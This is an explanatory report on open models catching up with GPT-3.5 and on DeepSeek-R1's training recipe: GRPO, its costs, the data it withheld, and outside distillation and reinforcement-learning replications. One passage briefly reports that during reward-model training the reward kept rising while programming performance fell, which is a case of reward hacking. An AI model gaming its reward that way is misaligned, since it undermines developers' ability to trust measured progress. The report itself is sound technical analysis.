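This is σ(A − B) on a different scale, so the site rates chatbots much as OpenAI's reward model scores replies. In May 2023, Arena reported a substantial gap between the best proprietary models, which included GPT-3.5, and all the others. By early December, only a few points separated GPT-3.5 Turbo from the best open-weight models, according to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023). *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the ranking from 22 December, in which the chat version of Mixtral is slightly ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Meta's Llama 3 70B had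 a clear lead over GPT-3.5 Turbo in the late May 2024 ratings listed in *MixEval* (2024).

| Date of ratings | Best open-weight model listed | Rating | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Expected share of wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 December 2023 | Tulu 2 70B | 1105 | 1112 | 49% |
| 22 December 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | 1121 | 1117 | 51% |
| 27 May 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 1208 | 1102 | 65% |

The December ratings are too close to separate the models. Tulu 2 had 2,922 votes, which gives its rating a standard error of roughly 6 points. It was already statistically tied with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Mixtral's 4-point lead is best read as a tie. Mixtral and GPT-3.5 also had similar scores on other tests. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations graded by GPT-4, Mixtral scored 8.30 and the latest GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 8.32. On MMLU's exam questions, Mixtral's base model scored 70.6% and GPT-3.5 scored 70.0%.

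Cloutier and colleagues date the match seven months later, to July 2024, when Llama 3.1 405B scored 86 on their composite for this period. The composite averages four tests: GSM8K's word problems, HumanEval's programming tasks, TriviaQA's factual questions and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. A score of 100 represents the period's best results. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and Llama 2 70B only 39.9.

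Part of the difference is that voters, like the crowd workers who rated ChatGPT's imitators, mostly judge replies by eye, which favors a good chat style. In LMSYS's December ratings, Vicuna-33B, a later and larger Vicuna trained to imitate ChatGPT, was 24 points ahead of Llama 2-Chat 70B, even though Meta had paid for RLHF. The composite gives no credit for style, and one of its four tests mostly measures recall of facts. On the TriviaQA questions in *MixEval*, which mixes questions from older benchmarks, GPT-3.5 Turbo scores slightly higher than even Llama 3 70B, 85.2 to 83.1, though it trails by about 4 points on the whole benchmark.

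Cloutier and colleagues discuss no open model between Mixtral and Llama 3.1 405B, so they leave out Llama 3 70B, which came out in April 2024. Within weeks, it was ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo in both votes and *MixEval*'s overall score. It may well have been ahead on their composite too, although its weaker recall of facts leaves some doubt.

GPT-3.5 also changed over this period. Jiang and colleagues report that it scored 57.1% on the GSM8K math benchmark, while Lambert and colleagues report 74.3% for a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Some of the gap may come from the prompts, which contained different numbers of solved examples, but an open model that matched the lower score would still be about 17 points below the higher one.

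Rival labs probably matched ChatGPT in user preference in December 2023, a little over a year after its launch. They probably matched its accuracy on math, code and factual questions in spring 2024, and July 2024 is a safe upper limit.

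## DeepSeek-R1's recipe and the models trained on its reasoning traces

DeepSeek built R1 with SFT, reward models and reinforcement learning, which other groups had spent 2023 and 2024 learning to use. The main change was that a program judged most of the answers, instead of a person or a reward model. DeepSeek also let anyone read R1's reasoning, whereas OpenAI had hidden o1's. Outside groups could therefore train on R1's traces long before they could rerun its training, and some had datasets ready within two weeks.

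### R1-Zero, trained without examples

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3-Base, which it had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the researchers skipped SFT because they thought human-written solutions would limit the model, as these often leave out the checking and second thoughts that led to the answer.

A base model only continues text, so the team put each question into a short template describing a conversation between a user and an assistant. In the template, the assistant thinks first and then answers, with markers around each part. The team kept the template minimal so that any reasoning habits would have to come from training.

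The reward gave equal weight to two rules. The accuracy rule scored 1 for a correct final answer, or for code that passed hidden tests, and 0 otherwise. The format rule checked that the reasoning was between its markers. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically.

Neither rule measured the quality of the reasoning. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the R1 paper for Nature, points out in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that this method rewards every token of a response that ends correctly, including tangents and dead ends. A trace can therefore help the model without showing how it solved the problem.

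Training ran for 10,400 steps. In each step the model wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions, for a total of more than 5 million responses. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Responses also grew much longer, and words like "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. DeepSeek describes an "aha moment" late in training, when the use of "wait" jumped after step 8,000. But at step 8,200 the team doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and the score jumped too. The higher limit probably caused some of the change.

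### How GRPO scores a response

PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, judges each response against a value model's prediction. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) instead has the model answer the same question several times and compares the answers with each other. If the model writes G responses and they earn rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of response i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

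where std is the standard deviation. Suppose 4 of 16 responses are correct, and leave the format reward aside. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct response gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.

| Correct responses out of 16 | Mean reward | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.06 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
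| 4 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 | 0.75 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 16 | 1 | 0 | – |

A rare success on a hard question changes the model far more than another success on an easy one. If the responses to a question are all right or all wrong, the model learns nothing from it.

To turn advantages into training, let ρ_i be the probability that the current model gives to response i, divided by the probability that the model gave it when writing it. Training maximizes the average over the group of

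min( ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i ) − β KL

The first part raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the others. The clip function keeps ρ_i within a fixed range, so raising a probability beyond 1 + ε times its old value brings no further gain. In R1's first round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek set ε to 10, which puts that limit at 11 times the old value. The team found that a smaller ε cut off the corrections for many tokens and a larger one could make training unstable.

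KL is a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. With x for the reference copy's probability divided by the current model's, it equals

x − log x − 1

which is zero when the two agree. Doubling a response's probability makes x = 0.5 and the penalty 0.19. DeepSeek set β to 0.001, so the actual cost is only 0.0002, and it replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps. InstructGPT's penalty was there to keep the model near its starting point, whereas R1-Zero could move a long way.

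Dropping the value model saves a lot of memory, because a value model is usually about as large as the model in training. It also avoids having to predict the reward from an unfinished response, which is hard because a long response may reverse itself halfway through. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the version published in Nature, compares PPO and GRPO on a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse with the usual default for one of its settings, but came close to GRPO after careful tuning. GRPO's advantage is therefore mostly that it uses less memory and needs less tuning, and a group that already had well-tuned PPO software could probably have used that.

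The starting model mattered more. Kambhampati told Science News that if all of the model's guesses are wrong, "There is no learning signal whatsoever." With 16 tries and a chance p of getting each one right, the probability of at least one correct response is

1 − (1 − p)^16

When a model has probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds is 93% if p is 15%, 15% if p is 1%, and under 2% if p is 0.1%. DeepSeek's early experiments fit this. Its models with 7 and 16 billion parameters made no meaningful progress on the AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer. Reinforcement learning started working on models with 32 billion parameters or more.

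### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was hard to use because it mixed English and Chinese within one trace and was poor at writing and ordinary conversation. DeepSeek trained R1 in four more stages to fix these problems.

R1's recipe started with a small set of examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The team collected several thousand questions, had R1-Zero answer each one several times, and threw out responses that were wrong or unreadable. People rewrote some of the traces in a more natural style, an earlier DeepSeek chat model rewrote the rest to match, and people checked the results. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while R1 writes "I". DeepSeek says it chose this style mainly because users like it, and warns that the style may lead them to trust the model too much.

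DeepSeek then trained the model with a long round of reinforcement learning like R1-Zero's, adding a reward for the share of words in the reasoning trace that were in the intended language.

In the third stage, the team used the model to generate about 600,000 reasoning examples and kept only correct responses. It added about 200,000 general examples, partly from the SFT data for DeepSeek's existing chat model, V3. Then it fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole set. DeepSeek carried forward only about 4 billion tokens of text, so R1 contains no weights from the earlier stages. R1 is therefore itself partly distilled from its own prototype.

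The last stage was 1,700 more steps of reinforcement learning. For the final 400, the team added general requests and used two reward models to score the responses for helpfulness and safety. V3 had judged the 66,000 pairs of responses used to train the helpfulness model, so DeepSeek didn't need contractors to rank responses, as OpenAI had for InstructGPT. The team kept the training with reward models short because, in one test, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell.

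| Stage | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | Following format instructions (IFEval) | Chat quality judged by GPT-4 (ArenaHard) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 1,444 | 46.6 | 53.6 |
| After the starting examples | 59.0% | 1,534 | 71.7 | 77.0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 1,687 | 72.0 | 73.2 |
| After SFT on 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 1,746 | 78.1 | 75.6 |
| R1 | 79.8% | 2,029 | 83.3 | 92.3 |

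The starting examples made the model more pleasant but much worse at math, and the later stages restored its math ability. The final R1 beat R1-Zero by only 2 points on the AIME and scored lower on GPQA's science questions (71.5% against 75.8%). The extra stages mostly improved programming, instruction following and conversation. A group that only wants a strong math model could skip them.

The later version of DeepSeek's paper also compares R1 more fairly with OpenAI's o1. The December 2024 version of o1 scored 79.2% on the same AIME and 2,061 on Codeforces, about the same as R1 on both.

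### Six smaller models

DeepSeek then used the 800,000 examples to fine-tune six open-weight models from Alibaba (Qwen) and Meta (Llama). It used only SFT and left reinforcement learning on these models to others. Hugging Face later retested all six.

| Starting model | AIME 2024, DeepSeek's test | AIME 2024, Hugging Face's test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 30.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 50.8 |
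| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 69.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 43.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 63.0 |

Hugging Face's scores are lower for five of the six. The later version of DeepSeek's paper reports 64 responses per problem, the same number Hugging Face used, so the gap probably comes from some other difference in test settings. Comparisons between a copy and DeepSeek's models are more reliable when the same tester scored both.

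DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning without a teacher on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. After more than 10,000 steps, it scored 47.0% on the AIME, compared with 72.6% for the same model fine-tuned on R1's traces. Small groups had a strong reason to start with distillation, which was much cheaper and worked much better at this size.

### What R1 cost

DeepSeek trained R1 on 512 Nvidia H800 chips. It lists three costs, and prices them at an assumed rental rate of $2 per chip-hour.

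| Item | H800 chip-hours | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training R1-Zero (198 hours) | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the SFT data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 (about 80 hours) | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The total leaves out pretraining the base model, which Scientific American says cost about $6 million, about 20 times the cost of everything in the table. The table also omits the trial runs on smaller models, the distilled models, staff and the people who edited and checked the traces. The researchers also tried and dropped two other approaches. One used a reward model to grade each step of the reasoning, and the other searched through many partial answers, as game-playing programs do.

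DeepSeek had also released V3-Base, though, so a rival could download the base model for free. If it had DeepSeek's data and equally efficient software, it could repeat the rest of the training for roughly $294,000.

### What DeepSeek withheld

According to the paper, the training questions were 26,000 math problems, 17,000 programming contest problems, 8,000 bug fixes, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. DeepSeek did not publish these questions or the 800,000 SFT examples. The paper announces a public release but has "xxx" in place of the link. DeepSeek says it gave the data to Nature's referees as an attachment.

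The published counts are also inconsistent. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, or about 333,000 questions counting repeats, which DeepSeek describes as 1.6 passes through the data. That implies a dataset of about 208,000 questions, more than twice the number of reasoning problems in the list. Either R1-Zero trained on questions that the list omits or DeepSeek counts passes in some other way, but an outsider can't tell which.

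Outsiders also lacked the training code and, at first, most of the settings. The Interconnects newsletter article *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025), published the day after the release, noted that DeepSeek added several rewards together without giving their scales, which made the formula hard to use. It called the missing data "absolutely crucial". Outside groups had spent months finding their own settings by the time DeepSeek published more of its settings, including the unusually large ε.

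Peer review therefore made the recipe much clearer without making it repeatable. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a post by an AI governance researcher who critiqued the Nature article, recommends requiring researchers to document their training data in a standard form and having independent auditors check the work.

### Did R1 learn from OpenAI's models?

The suspicion that DeepSeek trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs covers several different things, and the evidence is not equally good for each.

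DeepSeek probably did not copy o1's reasoning, which is the most serious version of the claim. OpenAI never showed users o1's raw traces, and V3-Base's pretraining data ends in July 2024, two months before OpenAI announced o1. DeepSeek told Nature's referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It also tested its method on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, before any o1 output existed. Reinforcement learning took that model to 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. The test shows that the method can work without o1, though 22.3% is far below R1-Zero's 77.9%.

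A milder claim is that V3-Base picked up ability from ChatGPT answers in its web data. DeepSeek concedes this may have happened. It could matter because GRPO works only if the base model already gets some answers right, a point Science News also raises. But V3, the chat model built on V3-Base, scored 39.2% on the AIME, while OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 9.3%, so accidental copying of weaker models is unlikely to be the main source of V3's skill at math.

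One of DeepSeek's denials concerns reasoning examples, and another concerns the last phase of pretraining. Neither covers the source of the V3 chat data, part of which DeepSeek reused in R1's 200,000 general examples.

Outside researchers mostly accept DeepSeek's account. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Scientific American that the rebuttal was "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who reviewed the paper for Nature, said he couldn't be completely sure, but that other labs' replication attempts suggested the recipe was good enough without OpenAI's examples. According to Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said in January 2025 that DeepSeek had found ideas similar to those behind o1. R1's reasoning therefore probably came from reinforcement learning, on a base model whose training data included some text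 written by ChatGPT.

### Training on R1's traces

The groups that copied R1 used its outputs openly and with DeepSeek's permission. Interconnects had predicted that most researchers would skip the R1-Zero step and said that R1 itself was probably the easiest source of starting examples.

Most projects collected problems with known answers, had R1 solve them, discarded the wrong solutions, and fine-tuned an open-weight model on the rest. The problems were easy to find because public collections such as NuminaMath held hundreds of thousands of them.

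Getting the solutions was more work. R1's responses averaged about 6,000 tokens, and some ran past 20,000. Hugging Face first ran R1 on 16 chips, which left so little spare memory that it could handle only 8 requests at a time, compared with 32 requests on 32 chips. The engineers also stopped sending requests in batches, since each batch had to wait for its slowest response.

Groups without such machines could pay DeepSeek for R1's output. Interconnects lists R1's launch price as $2.19 per million output tokens. Hugging Face's Open-R1 project collected two to four traces for each of 220,000 problems, or roughly 2.6 to 5.3 billion tokens, which would have cost about $6,000 to $12,000 at that price.

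Checking the answers is difficult because a program may not recognize that two expressions are equal, or may miss an answer in an unexpected place. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of replication projects, reports that Bespoke Labs kept 25% of R1's math solutions when it checked them with simple rules, and 73% when it had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini judge them. The rules had probably rejected many good solutions, although GPT-4o-mini may also have been lenient and accepted some bad ones. Open-R1 used both methods, checking most traces with a math-checking program and 12% with a Llama model.

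The projects differed most in how they chose problems. The Light-R1 team had a 1.5-billion-parameter model try a million math problems and kept about 76,000 that the model usually got wrong. The team later picked out about 3,000 harder ones for a second round of training. The s1 team selected 1,000 questions from a pool of 59,000 drawn from 16 sources. The LIMO team started with tens of millions of problems and kept 817, with solutions from people and several models, including R1. The AM team instead used 1.4 million examples, including some that weren't reasoning tasks.

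### How close the copies came

The table gives the scores each project reported, mostly as listed in Zhang and colleagues' survey. The dates refer to the data. Projects without an exact date appeared within about 100 days of R1, or by the end of April 2025, judging by the survey's title.

| Project | Data public | Training examples | Starting model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
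| **32 billion parameters** | | | | | |
| DeepSeek's distilled model | Withheld | 800,000 | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | – |
| Bespoke-Stratos | By 2 February 2025 | 17,000 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 63.3 | – |
| OpenThoughts | By 2 February 2025 | 114,000 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 68.0 | 49.3 |
| s1 (version 1.1) | By about April 2025 | 1,000 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 56.7 | 50.0 |
| LIMO | By about April 2025 | 817 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 57.1 | 44.5 |
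| Light-R1 | By about April 2025 | 76,000, then about 3,000 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 73.0 | 64.3 |
| AM | By about April 2025 | 1.4 million | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.7 | – |
| **7 billion parameters** | | | | | |
| DeepSeek's distilled model | Withheld | 800,000 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | – |
| OpenThoughts | By 2 February 2025 | 114,000 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.3 | 23.3 |
| Open-R1 | 10 February 2025 | 94,000 of its 220,000 problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 36.7 | 40.0 |
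| Open-R1, final version | 26 May 2025 | 350,000 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.7 | – |

At 32 billion parameters, AM and Light-R1 matched DeepSeek's distilled model within about 100 days. AM is the more direct comparison because it started from the same base model as DeepSeek's. Most of the others started from Instruct versions, which Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions. Light-R1 was trained on a tenth as many examples as DeepSeek's model, but all of them were math, while DeepSeek's set also covered code, science and general requests.

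The results for s1 and LIMO are more surprising. Training on about 1,000 examples took a 32-billion-parameter model to 57%, 10 points higher than a model of the same size reached in DeepSeek's experiment with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The starting models and testers differ, so the exact gap means little. But a thousand examples can't contain much mathematics. The model probably learned from them to work at length and check itself, using what it already knew from pretraining. This fits the explanation that Gudibande and colleagues gave for ChatGPT's imitators. Unlike those models, R1's imitators improved on hard tests, because the traces included the working as well as the finished reply.

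The small models depended more on the details of the recipe. On 10 February, 21 days after R1's release, Hugging Face announced its set of 220,000 traces and reported that models trained on it matched DeepSeek's distilled ones. The 7-billion-parameter model in the survey came close to DeepSeek's on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems (90.6 against 92.8), but was about 19 points behind on the 2024 AIME. Hugging Face trained this model on what it considered the best 94,000 problems, so poor data selection is not an obvious explanation for the gap.

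Hugging Face got a better match on 26 May, 126 days after R1. Its *OpenR1-Distill-7B* describes a model that started from the same base as DeepSeek's and trained on 350,000 traces in math, code and science. The team ran ten experiments to choose the settings, including the learning rate, and found that the method of extending the model's context window for long traces made no real difference. The final run used eight chips.

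| Benchmark | Open-R1's final 7B model | DeepSeek's distilled 7B model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 52.7 | 51.3 |
| MATH-500 | 89.0 | 93.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 52.8 | 52.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 39.4 | 37.4 |

Hugging Face tested both models in the same way, which makes this the most reliable comparison available. The AIME gap is within the noise of a 30-problem test, and Open-R1's model was slightly ahead in programming and behind on MATH-500. DeepSeek later disclosed that it had used two to three passes through the data, compared with Hugging Face's five, and twice Hugging Face's learning rate. The models were similar despite these differences, so the exact training settings seem to matter little once a group has good traces and a suitable base model.

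All these projects trained on R1's traces, so matching R1 shows little about whether a group could train a reasoning model on its own. A model trained this way can still beat R1 on a narrow task. In March 2025, Hugging Face reported that a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's solutions to 10,000 programming contest problems outperformed R1 on a set of very hard olympiad problems.

### Test problems in the training data

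Some of the scores may also be too high, because a model can remember the answers to benchmark problems that appear in its training data. Zhang and colleagues found that only the Light-R1 and LIMO reports explicitly described checking for this against the usual benchmarks, although their summary of s1 also mentions such a check. The Light-R1 team found that some MATH-500 problems had leaked into several public datasets, including OpenThoughts, Open-R1 and Bespoke-Stratos. Many projects also drew on the same collections, especially NuminaMath, so one leak could affect several models.

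DeepSeek's checks were more thorough. It removed any text that shared ten consecutive words or symbols with a test question or solution, which eliminated about six million pretraining documents in math alone. For R1's later stages, it used only competition problems from before 2023. It admits that matching text this way can't catch a reworded problem.

The 2025 AIME is a better guide, because its problems were too new to be in most of the collections. All four 32-billion-parameter copies with scores for both years did worse on it than on the 2024 test. s1 fell by about 7 points, Light-R1 by 9, LIMO by 13 and OpenThoughts by 19. The 2025 problems may have been harder for these models, and each test has only 30. Still, Light-R1, which had checked its data, fell less than OpenThoughts, which had reported no check, as would be expected if test problems had leaked into the training data.

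## Repeating R1's reinforcement learning

Training on R1's traces let other groups benefit from DeepSeek's reinforcement learning without running it themselves. Running it required problems with checkable answers, software that alternates between generating responses and training on them, and settings that DeepSeek had mostly not published. Hugging Face's Open-R1 project has reported finishing only the distillation step of its three-step plan. The other two steps were to repeat R1-Zero's pure reinforcement learning and then to take a base model through all of R1's training stages. Other groups got further, and the quickest had a version running within days.

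### Small demonstrations

By 24 January 2025, four days after R1's release, a group at UC Berkeley had a small-scale version of its reinforcement learning working. In *TinyZero*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen2.5 base models on multiplication and on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines a few given numbers to reach a target. The model with 3 billion parameters learned to try a combination, check it and search for another, but the one with 0.5 billion never learned to reason. Training for the 3-billion-parameter model ran on two chips, and the group estimated that repeating the experiment would cost under $30.

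Countdown is an easy test of the method because a program can check any answer exactly and a model that guesses will sometimes be right. The experiment showed that R1-Zero's training loop works on a small scale, but it did not show that the loop could make a model good at contest math.

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, tried contest math a day later. Their project, SimpleRL-Reason, started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that Alibaba had pretrained on extra math data. They ran PPO on 8,000 problems, without supervised fine-tuning or a reward model. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 16.7% to 33.3%.

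The AIME score rose from 5 problems out of 30 to 10. Every AIME score the group lists is a whole number of problems, so each probably comes from one attempt per problem, and the standard error at 33.3% is about 8.6 points. The average over five math tests is better evidence. It rose from 30.2% to 48.8% with reinforcement learning, whereas SFT on the same 8,000 problems lowered it to 26.5%. The group says it had completed many of the experiments before DeepSeek released R1 and had arrived at a similar method independently, so the five days don't measure how fast anyone could reproduce R1-Zero.

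### Matching DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter test

DeepSeek had given outsiders a convenient target. Its reinforcement learning took Qwen2.5-32B, a base model anyone could download, to 47.0% on the 2024 AIME.

Researchers from ByteDance and Tsinghua University tried plain GRPO on the same model and reached only 30%. *DAPO* (2025) describes how they closed the gap, reaching 50% with several changes to the algorithm and rewards. It also suggests that DeepSeek's paper may have omitted critical training details. The researchers published the method, its code and 17,000 training problems on 17 March 2025, 56 days after R1.

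*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also reported matching DeepSeek that March. Its model, trained with PPO instead of GRPO, scored 48.1% on the AIME, 92.2% on MATH-500 (DeepSeek's scored 91.6%) and 55.5% on GPQA Diamond (DeepSeek's scored 55.0%). The team released everything, including the training data, which grew from 57,000 problems to 129,000. The gaps between these models' scores and DeepSeek's are all less than one AIME problem is worth, so both groups are best described as having matched DeepSeek.

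Hu and colleagues say Open-Reasoner-Zero needed a tenth of DeepSeek's training steps, but its steps were much larger. In each step the model wrote 64 responses to each of 128 problems, or 8,192 in all, so the 1,200-step run produced 9.8 million responses. If DeepSeek's 10,000-step run used the same batch size as R1-Zero (512 responses), it produced about 5 million, roughly half as many.

Later groups got better results from reinforcement learning than DeepSeek had. Zhang and colleagues' survey lists 60.4% for VAPO, a version of PPO that ByteDance applied to the same base model. DeepSeek got 72.6%, about 12 points more, by training this model on R1's traces, so distillation still worked better at this size.

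The results for small models depended mostly on the base model. DeepSeek had made no meaningful progress on the AIME with its own 7-billion-parameter model, and Open-Reasoner-Zero's 7-billion version reached only 17.9%. But a group that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 43.3%, and Xiaomi reached 56.4% with a 7-billion-parameter base model it had pretrained itself. DeepSeek's finding that reinforcement learning needs at least 32 billion parameters was probably true of its own base models but not of small models in general.

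### Starting from a reasoning model

Some of the best-known "replications" relied on R1's traces. DeepScaleR, which Luo, Tan and colleagues released in February 2025, started from the smallest model DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Reinforcement learning on 40,000 math problems raised its AIME score from 28.8% to 43.1%, above the 40.0% the group lists for o1-preview.

The project is still useful for its cost figures. The group estimated that repeating DeepSeek's procedure directly, with about 8,000 steps and responses of at least 32,000 tokens, would take at least 70,000 A100 GPU-hours even for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its own run took 3,800 GPU-hours and cost $4,500. At the same hourly rate, the direct version would have cost about $83,000. Most of the saving came from starting with a model that could already reason and from keeping responses short at first. The group raised the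 length limit to 16,000 tokens at step 1,040 and to 24,000 at step 1,520.

Skywork, a Chinese developer, applied the same idea to a bigger model. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company further trained DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled model, which then scored 82.2% on the 2024 AIME and 73.3% on the 2025 test. R1 had scored 79.8% on the 2024 test. By May 2025 an outside group could beat R1 on contest math with a model a twentieth of its size, but only by starting from one trained on R1's outputs.

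Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) started from Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B and report in *INTELLECT-2* that they improved on it. In reinforcement learning, most of the computing goes into writing the model's responses, and the machines that write them hardly need to communicate with each other. The company Prime Intellect therefore had volunteers' machines around the world write the responses, some of them on consumer graphics cards, and did the training on its own machines.

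Because the volunteers were strangers, one might submit answers from a smaller model or pick only easy questions. To prevent this, the software assigned each machine its questions by a fixed formula and required it to send a compressed record of the model's internal values with each response. A trusted machine could check that record up to 100 times faster than the volunteer's machine had generated the response.

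### Runs closer to R1's size

In June 2025, 141 days after R1, Mistral published the first well-documented large run from outside China. Its report, *Magistral* (2025), says that Mistral relied only on its own models and software and used no traces from other reasoning models. The company applied reinforcement learning alone to Mistral Medium 3, whose size it has not disclosed, and the model's AIME 2024 score rose from 26.8% to 73.6%. This was probably the closest anyone came in 2025 to independently rerunning R1-Zero, which scored 77.9%.

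The Allen Institute's Olmo 3, released in November 2025, has the most complete public record. The institute published the pretraining data, the code and the intermediate versions of its 7- and 32-billion-parameter models, so outsiders can follow the whole path from raw text to reasoning model. But it trained its main reasoning models on other models' reasoning traces before reinforcement learning, so they are not independent of R1 and its successors.

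*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), published about 18 months after R1, was the first detailed public account of applying R1-Zero's method to a larger model than DeepSeek's. The team used 320 Nvidia H200 chips to train a base model from Ant Group with a trillion parameters, 63 billion of them active for each token. After the first stage of reinforcement learning, the model scored 89.1% on the 2024 AIME, 11 percentage points above R1-Zero. A base model with 104 billion parameters scored 71.2% after the same stage.

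The team then put the trillion-parameter model through a cycle much like R1's. They collected its shortest correct traces, cut the parts the model flagged as redundant, and trained the original base model on the result. After more reinforcement learning, the model scored 93.5% on the 2024 test and 92.5% on the 2026 test, compared with 98.3% on the 2026 test for the best commercial model in the team's comparison. This shows that the recipe works on another lab's base model, though the team changed the algorithm as well as the model and tested only mathematics.

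| Run | Date | Starting model | AIME 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **From a model with no reasoning traces** | | | |
| TinyZero | 24 January 2025 | Qwen2.5-3B | Not tested |
| SimpleRL-Reason | 25 January 2025 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 33.3 |
| DAPO | 17 March 2025 | Qwen2.5-32B | 50.0 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | March 2025 | Qwen2.5-32B | 48.1 |
| VAPO | April 2025 | Qwen2.5-32B | 60.4 |
| Magistral Medium | June 2025 | Mistral Medium 3 | 73.6 |
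| Ring-Zero, first stage | July 2026 | Ling-2.5, 1 trillion parameters | 89.1 |
| **From a model trained on R1's traces** | | | |
| DeepScaleR | February 2025 | DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B | 43.1 |
| Skywork-OR1 | May 2025 | DeepSeek's distilled 32B | 82.2 |

### What reproducers had to work out

The DAPO team added its fixes one at a time and recorded the score after each, which shows roughly how much DeepSeek's missing details affected the score.

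| Change, added in this order | AIME 2024 |
| --- | --- |
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore responses that hit the length limit | 36 |
| Let unlikely tokens gain probability faster | 38 |
| Penalize overlong responses gradually | 41 |
| Give every token equal weight | 42 |
| Replace questions that the model always or never solves | 50 |

A different order would have given different gains for each change, so the individual figures are only a guide.

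GRPO uses clipping to limit how far one round of training can raise a token's probability. At the usual setting, ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% can reach only 1.2%, while a token at 90% can reach 100%. Training therefore reinforces what the model already tends to write and does little for rare tokens. In the DAPO team's first runs, the responses to a question soon became nearly identical, which left the model with nothing new to learn from. This failure is called entropy collapse. To counter it, the team raised ε to 0.28 for the upper limit and kept it at 0.2 for the lower one.

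DeepSeek's own ε was 10, so outsiders had been right to raise the value but had raised it far less. Tang and colleagues also went further than the DAPO team, allowing a ratio of up to 5. They kept updating on tokens that had passed the limit, whereas GRPO would have stopped.

**Length.** GRPO averages the corrections within each response before it averages over responses. If a response has advantage A and L tokens, each token gets a push proportional to

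A / L

A wrong answer of 10,000 tokens therefore gets a tenth of the per-token penalty of a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this favors short correct responses and long wrong ones. Their version of the algorithm, Dr. GRPO, drops the division by response length, L. The DAPO team made much the same change by averaging over all the tokens in a batch.

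Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation. When one of 16 responses is correct, GRPO gives it an advantage of 3.87, and when eight are correct, it gives each of them 1. Without the division, the advantages are 0.94 and 0.5, so questions that are very hard or very easy for the model no longer dominate the training.

Weighting every token equally also has a drawback, which appeared only in longer runs. Tang and colleagues found that it helps at the start, when a base model writes too little, but later makes responses grow without limit, because long correct answers get the most total reinforcement. After the first stage, they switched back to averaging within each response.

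**Difficulty.** A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a question it always or never solves, so the DAPO team kept drawing questions until the batch held only those the model solved in some attempts but not others. Hu and colleagues filtered out problems that were too easy or that no model could solve, then trained for the last 100 steps on 13,000 problems that their model had solved fewer than 4 times in 64 attempts.

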